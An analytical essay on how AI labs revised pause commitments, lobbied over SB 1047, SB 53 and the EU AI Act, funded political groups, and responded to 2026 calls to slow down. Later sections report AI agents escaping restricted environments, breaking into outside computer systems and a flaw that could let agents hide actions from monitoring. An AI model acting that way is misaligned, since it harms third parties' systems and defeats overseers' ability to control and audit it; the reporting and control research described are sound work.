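Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover the situation it says it is worried about, in which a close rival has weak safeguards. The second promise applies only if all competitors are careful, so a single careless one is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic also has to delay only when the evidence is clear or strong. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, in which case the policy lets it continue.

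The company has since revised the text several times. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, and later that month it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments about competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned, in a roadmap of 19 October, a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January 2027. That framework would contain proposals for public policy, and so far Anthropic has not restored the general promise to pause.

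### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to Time magazine by saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while others pressed ahead (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). He also saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, in the opinion newsletter Tech Trenches, says Kaplan presented the rewrite as a renewed commitment to safety. A board member wrote that the company wanted flexibility instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

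When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it said it had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive, and it said that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

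The American government had also moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than safety. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

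These reasons support different changes. Ambiguous tests are a reason to develop better tests, or to treat an unclear result as a warning, which Anthropic had been doing. An impossible safeguard would be a much better reason to reconsider a promise, because waiting for it could mean stopping indefinitely. Of these reasons, only competition explains why the new promises depend on what rivals do.

Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued, "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for a situation it expected, which may have been close. Two weeks earlier, the company had written that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it concluded that the model had not.

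### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta wrote

OpenAI revised its safety policy to account for competitors ten months before Anthropic did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the situation had really changed and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

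OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's revision in one way, because it applies only after a rival has done something dangerous and requires OpenAI to tell the public how it is responding. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the condition that it do better than the rival with only a few. The condition about overall risk therefore matters more, and OpenAI judges whether it has met it.

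Google DeepMind was vaguer. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, it argued that some safeguards do society much less good if only one developer adopts them, and said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did the same. It did not specify what a rival would have to do before DeepMind relaxed its approach, or promise to announce the change.

Meta kept a stopping rule in the framework it published that month. It promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical level of risk if it could not reduce the danger. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta had listed. So although the framework had no separate clause about competition, Meta could argue that its model was below the critical level if a competitor's model already made the same catastrophe possible.

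The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index concluded that all four companies had weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

### Does pausing alone only help careless rivals?

Suppose that a leading lab's next model carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that a pause to improve its safeguards would reduce this to 5 percent. A less careful rival has a probability q of overtaking the lab during the pause, and the rival's model would carry a 15 percent risk. If only the first model to arrive matters, the pause makes the world more dangerous when:

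15q + 5(1 − q) > 10

This is true if q is more than 50 percent. If the rival's model carried a 30 percent risk, the pause would backfire once q passed 20 percent. With a 12 percent risk, q would have to be above about 71 percent. All these figures are invented, but they show that Kaplan's argument needs a rival that is likely to overtake and is also a good deal more careless.

Reasonable evidence suggests that rivals are close. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A leader that stopped for a year would probably lose its place, but it might keep it after a six-week pause. So the argument is stronger against the open-ended pause Anthropic promised in 2023 than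 against a short one. Amodei evidently finds a short pause acceptable, since in November he delayed a training run by at least six weeks without waiting for his rivals.

The evidence that rivals are less careful is weaker for Anthropic's closest competitors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded Anthropic only slightly above OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but gave failing grades to xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. If those grades are roughly right, and the Chinese labs are as far behind as Amodei believes, the companies best placed to overtake Anthropic are about as careful as it is. Anthropic could reply that if it paused, OpenAI and Google would face the same choice, and that if they paused too, a less careful company would eventually take the lead. But that would require all the leading labs to stop for long enough for the others to catch up.

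Anthropic also believes that leading the field gives it influence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes one way Amodei uses that influence. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up, and adds in a footnote that the method also works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

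Anthropic's history suggests that it can be quite effective while behind its competitors. Tech Trenches puts the company's value at around $4 billion when it promised to pause. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging them. If it is right, it gained influence while it was much smaller by making a promise that would be expensive to keep. A lab that actually paused might also impress recruits, though some would prefer to work at a lab with newer models.

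The larger problem is that every lab in the race can use the same argument. All but the least careful lab could truthfully point to a less careful competitor, and the least careful might sincerely believe that it could too. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with each other, had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

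The argument also has no natural stopping point. The more dangerous a technology becomes, the more important it is that a careless lab doesn't get it first, so the same reasoning justifies the careful lab in continuing at any level of danger. It fails only when the careful lab's own model is so dangerous that being careful hardly helps. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026; previously cited as thezvi) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that things will go well if everyone does their job.

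Kaplan may still be right that stopping alone would do harm, even though rival labs say the same. But a reckless company would say it too, so outsiders would learn more if a lab said how large it thought its lead was, how much of that lead it would give up for safety, and what evidence would change its mind.

### Is an honest revision better than a broken promise?

Anthropic's 2023 policy left ASL-4 and the levels above it mostly undefined, so the company could have kept the policy's wording, written easy requirements for those levels and declared that it had complied. The company says it considered this and decided that it would undermine the policy's intended spirit. Instead, it openly rewrote the promise before it had reached those levels.

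That was better for everyone who might have relied on the promise. Governments and rivals may have been counting on the company to pause, and they should know beforehand if it doesn't intend to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments but later advocated the changes from inside the company, maintains that making such specific commitments was a mistake.

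Mowshowitz still thinks that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another's commitments. Tech Trenches had relied on them when it recommended Anthropic by name as one of two companies that got it right, partly because of the pause commitment. Its writer also built his own work around Anthropic's products. An early warning can limit the damage to people like him, but Anthropic still keeps what it had already gained from their trust.

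The mast metaphor also counts against the board member who used it, because Ulysses had his sailors tie him up knowing that he would want to get free when he heard the Sirens. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing has become hard, and Anthropic expected that from the start. In 2023, it said the ASL-3 requirements would be "difficult, binding constraints". It had also foreseen that rivals might build dangerous models, and had ruled that out as an excuse for breaking the promise.

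The change has done Anthropic little visible harm. It raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the month it rewrote the policy, and by the end of May investors valued it at $965 billion, according to Tech Trenches. The timing suggests that a public promise to pause that nobody outside the company could enforce did little to constrain Anthropic. It doesn't show that the valuation caused the rewrite, and the newsletter doesn't claim that it did.

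The company had options between an unlimited pause and the conditions it chose. It could have promised to pause unilaterally for a fixed period, say two months, whenever a model outgrew its safeguards, and then to resume only with the trust's approval and a published explanation. Such a pause would have been shorter than most of the leads Amodei describes. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a smaller step that Anthropic is now trying, a 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. The wait applies whatever rivals do, but Anthropic can continue after the 14 days even if the safeguards aren't ready.

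## Asking for regulation and lobbying over what it says

A lab that won't slow down alone can still ask for a rule that also binds its rivals, and some labs have been doing so since 2023. They have also tried to change or stop several rules that lawmakers wrote. A company can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill, so it helps to look at which clauses each lab objected to and who would have gained from its changes.

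### A licence in Washington and lighter duties in Brussels

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". A month later, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used documents he had obtained from the European Commission to show that OpenAI had argued for lighter treatment under the EU's draft AI Act.

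The draft EU AI Act put its strictest duties, such as traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had made a similar case. They wanted the strictest duties to fall on the company that applies a general model to a risky job, not the one that built it. Under that approach, a small recruitment firm that used GPT-3 to screen applicants would have to meet those duties, and OpenAI would not.

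OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It wanted exemptions for minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. It also wanted to update its systems for safety reasons without first waiting for a long official assessment.

OpenAI got much of what it asked for. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment on human-like output and included an exemption close to the one OpenAI had requested. Parliament gave makers of general-purpose models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training data, instead of treating the models as inherently high-risk.

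OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its views. The dates help its case a little, since it wrote the white paper before releasing ChatGPT and eight months before Altman testified. But in the same month that Altman called for a licence, he told reporters in London that he still had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply. He soon said it had no plans to leave. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but rejected proposals to make them "a regulatory floor".

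The licence Altman suggested was only an idea, so OpenAI gave up nothing by endorsing it, while the AI Act was close to becoming law. A licence might also have kept new companies out of the market, whereas the changes OpenAI sought in Brussels would have helped its competitors as much as itself.

### SB 1047

In 2024, California came close to enacting binding rules for frontier models. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to models trained with at least $100 million worth of computing power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would have had to plan for safety before training a model, then assess its risks and submit to a third-party audit before releasing it. The version the committee analysed also created a state division to oversee this process.

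On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill but would if the committee made all the changes Anthropic proposed. Its main objection was that the state could sue a developer over a poor safety plan before any harm had occurred. Anthropic thought safety research was too new for officials to know what a good plan contained. It wanted the law to make companies publish their plans, describe them honestly and share liability if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe.

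Under the original bill, the state could have sued a company because its plan left out a test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under Anthropic's version, the state could generally have sued only if the company had failed to follow its plan or lied about it, though the omission would have counted against the company in court after an attack. Liability after an attack gives companies a good reason to prevent damage they would have to pay for. It works less well for damage that would bankrupt them, and not at all for human extinction, which some of Anthropic's researchers fear.

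Many of Anthropic's other requests would have made the law easier on the company. It wanted to abolish the new state division, remove mentions of criminal penalties, narrow the protections for whistleblowers and extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

Anthropic also made a request that would have helped smaller companies. It proposed that a modified model should count as a new one only if the modification cost $10 million or a tenth of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. A start-up that spent $20 million adapting a $500 million model would have been exempt, because the cutoff would have been $50 million. The final bill set the cutoff at $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, so the same start-up would have had to comply.

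Lawmakers dropped the state division and greatly narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the result as about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. It now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this". It thought companies like itself could manage the burden but still worried that the rules for audits were vague. Amodei signed the letter, which didn't ask Newsom to sign the bill.

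OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the California AI safety bill. It argued that the federal government should handle risks such as chemical and nuclear weapons because they concern national security. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly fair, because OpenAI didn't argue that any particular duty on developers was wrong or too expensive, though it did object to giving state agencies responsibility for weapons risks.

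OpenAI's preference for federal rules is less convincing because it had not been pushing for equally strict ones. Its letter supported three bills in Congress. By the company's description, one gave congressional backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, and the other two widened access to research resources and trained workers. None would have created the licence that Altman had called for fifteen months earlier.

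Google and Meta sent Wiener their concerns about SB 1047, ThePrint reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and asked for a veto. Elon Musk supported the bill, which passed the Assembly 49 to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). The campaign page *Support for SB 1047* includes an endorsement from Imbue, a company that thought it might one day build models large enough for the bill to apply.

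Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it covered only the largest models. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argued that this threshold, which spared small companies, could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be equally dangerous.

### SB 53 and the argument over who should regulate

In 2025 Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53. The state Senate passed it 37–0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and Newsom signed it that September. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic had asked for similar transparency in July 2024, along with added liability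 for catastrophes, which the law does not include.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to let a developer meet California's requirements by signing the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have spared developers several overlapping sets of rules but left California depending on other governments' standards.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, consistent with its 2024 view that the federal government should regulate frontier models. But in February, Birnbaum had reported in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were lobbying aggressively against state safety rules across the country. Until Congress passes a law, a lab that defeats a state bill has fewer rules to follow, even if it sincerely prefers federal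 regulation. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic agreed that federal regulation might in theory be best for national security risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

Anthropic has since moved towards supporting stricter rules. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that governments should be able to stop the release of systems that fail safety standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. He also wanted compulsory third-party tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control. Such a law would let a government act before any harm occurred. Anthropic had resisted this in 2024, although it wrote at the time that more prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years".

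Amodei made his proposal four months after Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. Anthropic won't stop alone but wants everyone to face the same stopping rule, as a frightened lab would in the two-lab game. Congress hasn't passed the proposal, so Anthropic may never have to follow it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the labs reached a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

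Each signatory promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent auditor must both assess whether this monitoring works. A committee of independent directors then receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord does not set up a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor and will presumably pay it. An auditor that wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient, because a company that dislikes its methods can look for another. The accord also contains no penalty for a company that ignores it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

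The signatories of the White House AI accord accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

The promise of an outside audit still has some value, because a company that breaks it will do so publicly. But it is much weaker than the government veto Amodei proposed in June or the licence Altman proposed in 2023. Signing it doesn't show that either company had abandoned those ideas, since the administration wasn't offering them.

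### Where the political money went

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the accord for the company. He is also a leading donor to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The network supports candidates who want "a national regulatory framework on AI" instead of a patchwork of state laws, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

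Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) puts the contribution from Brockman and his wife at $25 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

Brockman gave this money as an individual. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that he abandoned a second donation of $25 million after massive pushback from OpenAI's employees. It would therefore be a mistake to treat Leading the Future's positions as OpenAI's, though legislators who receive the group's help will know that OpenAI's president helped fund it.

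Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates stronger safeguards, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, as Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the first donation to influence federal elections. Journalists had widely assumed that the money would pay for election campaigns. The company disclosed the restriction only when Transformer asked whether the donation complied with laws against political contributions by government contractors. It was open about the restriction when it announced the second donation.

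Despite the restriction, Public First Action can spend Anthropic's money on education and save other donors' money for campaigns, within the legal limits on a nonprofit. It can also run advertisements that stop just short of telling people how to vote. In one, the group declared that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Amodei and several Anthropic employees also gave $3.15 million of their own money to an associated super PAC, according to Hindustan Times.

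Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts Public First Action's fundraising at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The other $40 million could not have covered the $63 million that the wider Public First group says it spent on the midterms, so the group must either have raised more elsewhere or be counting some educational advertising in its total.

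The table below gives the results that NDTV Profit reported just after the November elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |
| Primary race of Alex Bores, New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

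Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence. The clearest contest between the two groups was the June primary of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. He lost, although Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. But Public First helped Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, win seats in the House of Representatives.

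Both groups had mostly withdrawn by the autumn. An analysis by The Intercept, published shortly before the vote and reported by HR NEWS, found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good, so candidates had little reason to want the industry's visible support. Even winning candidates did not always side with the groups that backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

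But Leading the Future can stop regulation with a minority of the Senate. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that an AI law needs 60 votes there. Forty-one senators can therefore block one, while Public First's supporters have to win those 60 votes, get the bill through the House and avoid a presidential veto.

These sums are large for politics but small for the companies and investors involved. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies and a few individuals gave to industry-affiliated groups before the midterms. Anthropic's share was $40 million, equal to a little over five hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The donations show which policies Anthropic favoured, but they were too small relative to its revenue to show how much it would give up for those policies.

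### Are the labs trying to shut out competitors?

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting regulation to sideline competitors. Vice President JD Vance was suspicious of the labs in general. He felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them" and thought it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, responded to the September warnings by calling for broader public participation in AI development. Mint lists him among the sceptics, along with Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, who asked whether large companies were trying to stifle competition.

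Anthropic maintains that its concern about safety is sincere, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). In October 2025, Amodei gave an answer that is easier to check. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million and that start-ups are among Anthropic's important customers.

Thresholds matter because many compliance costs are roughly fixed. Suppose a safety plan and an audit cost $2 million a year. That would be 10 percent of revenue for a start-up with revenue of $20 million, 0.4 percent for a company with $500 million, and about 0.003 percent for Anthropic. A rule that applied to everyone would therefore favour the largest labs. With a revenue threshold of $500 million, the start-up would pay nothing and no company above the threshold would pay more than 0.4 percent of its revenue.

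| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Models costing over $100 million to train, and some modified versions | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million | The six signatories |
| Outside audit | Compulsory, by an auditor the developer hires | Not required | Promised, by an auditor of the company's choice |
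| Government action before harm | Court orders, and some penalties | Fines for breaking the transparency rules | None |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked to comply through federal or European agreements | Signed |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Endorsed | Signed |

The large AI companies' positions on SB 1047 are hard to explain as an attempt to shut out small companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which were among the companies best able to afford compliance, all opposed the bill or raised concerns about it. Anthropic asked for a higher threshold on modified models, which would have exempted more start-ups.

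Companies can also shape a rule to spare themselves, and the evidence for this is much better. OpenAI argued in Brussels that its general-purpose models should be exempt from the strictest duties. In Sacramento, Anthropic asked for a later reporting deadline and less enforcement before harm occurs. This is regulatory capture in the broad sense, but nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleges. He thinks Anthropic wants too much regulation, but in July 2024 it asked for less than the bill contained.

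The charge is more serious when it comes from developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers can't recall a model after releasing it, and anyone can cheaply remove its safety training. Anthropic's 2024 proposal would have made developers share liability for some catastrophes that other people helped to cause. That would have been a much greater risk for a company like Meta, which was then publishing its models' weights, than for Anthropic, which keeps its weights private. No threshold fixes this, because the burden depends on how a company releases its models, not on its size.

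Someone who believed that open models could help terrorists would propose the same rule, so the rule doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive. A legislator can still reduce the advantage the rule gives closed labs, for instance by limiting an open developer's liability if outside experts tested the model with its safety training removed and found no serious danger. Anthropic's support for such a clause, or its opposition, would be better evidence of its motives than its donations are.

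## The 2026 appeals to slow down, and what the labs did

Anthropic appealed for slower AI development in June, September and November 2026, and each time it offered to do a little more on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the September appeal. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August and again in September, each time after a model got past the controls meant to contain it.

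### June: Anthropic would pause if others did

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how much of the company's research its own model, Claude, was doing. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a small training program. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

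Claude was weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had its models suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

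Anthropic concluded that AI systems might be able to build their own successors before most institutions were ready, and that slowing down would probably be good if it could work. But it wanted a way for labs in different countries to check that the others were holding back. Once that existed, it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" and could prove it. It did not say by how much or for how long.

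Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a lab that secretly carried on could take the lead. Governments had built verification systems for nuclear missiles, but that took decades. The company also acknowledged that one lab could pause immediately, but argued that this would change which lab was in front without starting the wider discussion it wanted.

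Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not believe Anthropic was making "a genuine call to slow down" and thought its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The newsletter Tech Trenches complained that Anthropic would never have to keep its pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse. The complaint is roughly right about how little the pledge required of Anthropic. The verification systems did not exist, so the company could carry on until somebody built them. It did promise to research how to build them, which it could do without waiting for anyone.

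Anthropic was also ending a delay of its own that month. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic had therefore already accepted a delay when it published its appeal, which did not commit it to another.

*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, dates the appeal to 4 June. It also mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with America's National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. If those reports are right, Chinese labs would have an obvious reason to distrust a verification scheme that Anthropic helped design.

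### September: slower, but without stopping

Over the summer, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The researcher Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic with his warning about extinction. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that Coxon's resignation and warning brought the subject to people well outside the industry.

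On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He believed that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The agents that had attacked Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

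Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. By 2026 they had a great deal to study, and he believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent the time on alignment.

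Amodei's plan had three steps, which companies could work on in any order. Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators with access like an employee's, whatever its rivals did. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, though Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

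Anthropic did not commit to slowing down alone. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he gave no target speed. He also expected that a coordinated slowdown would let labs do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A frightened lab in the two-lab game would want exactly this arrangement, but outsiders cannot tell from the plan how much advantage Anthropic would give up if coordination failed.

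Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised OpenAI would bring in evaluators on similar terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, as Alberto notes, and so did Elon Musk of xAI. But Musk said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

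Musk's version would not address the danger that Amodei had put first, because a lab that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one. Withholding models would reduce misuse by outsiders, but it could also leave the public less informed about how fast the labs were advancing.

The governments whose help Amodei needed were less encouraging. Alberto writes that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. The White House did take steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

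Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The September launch is weak evidence of insincerity, because Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 5.5 before Amodei's appeal, and he had not proposed to stop releases. Google's four models are more awkward for Hassabis, because Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

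### OpenAI's eleven days

On 20 September, eight days after Altman's endorsement, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It did so because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, not because of the endorsement. The August pause had evidently ended by then, since training was under way.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

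OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The three-week delay in announcing it matters for any agreement between labs, because a rival that had stopped to match OpenAI and relied on its public statements would have stayed idle while OpenAI was training.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study whether people can keep AI systems under control, published the results of an earlier pilot review. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

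Any company whose product was breaking into other people's computers would have reason to stop and repair it, which is a simpler explanation for the pauses than fear of extinction. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The pause still had some value, because the tests found serious flaws. But 11 days is about 3 percent of the extra year Amodei had hoped for, and OpenAI spent them more on containment than on understanding why its models misbehave.

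### Anthropic's six weeks

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the general round of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

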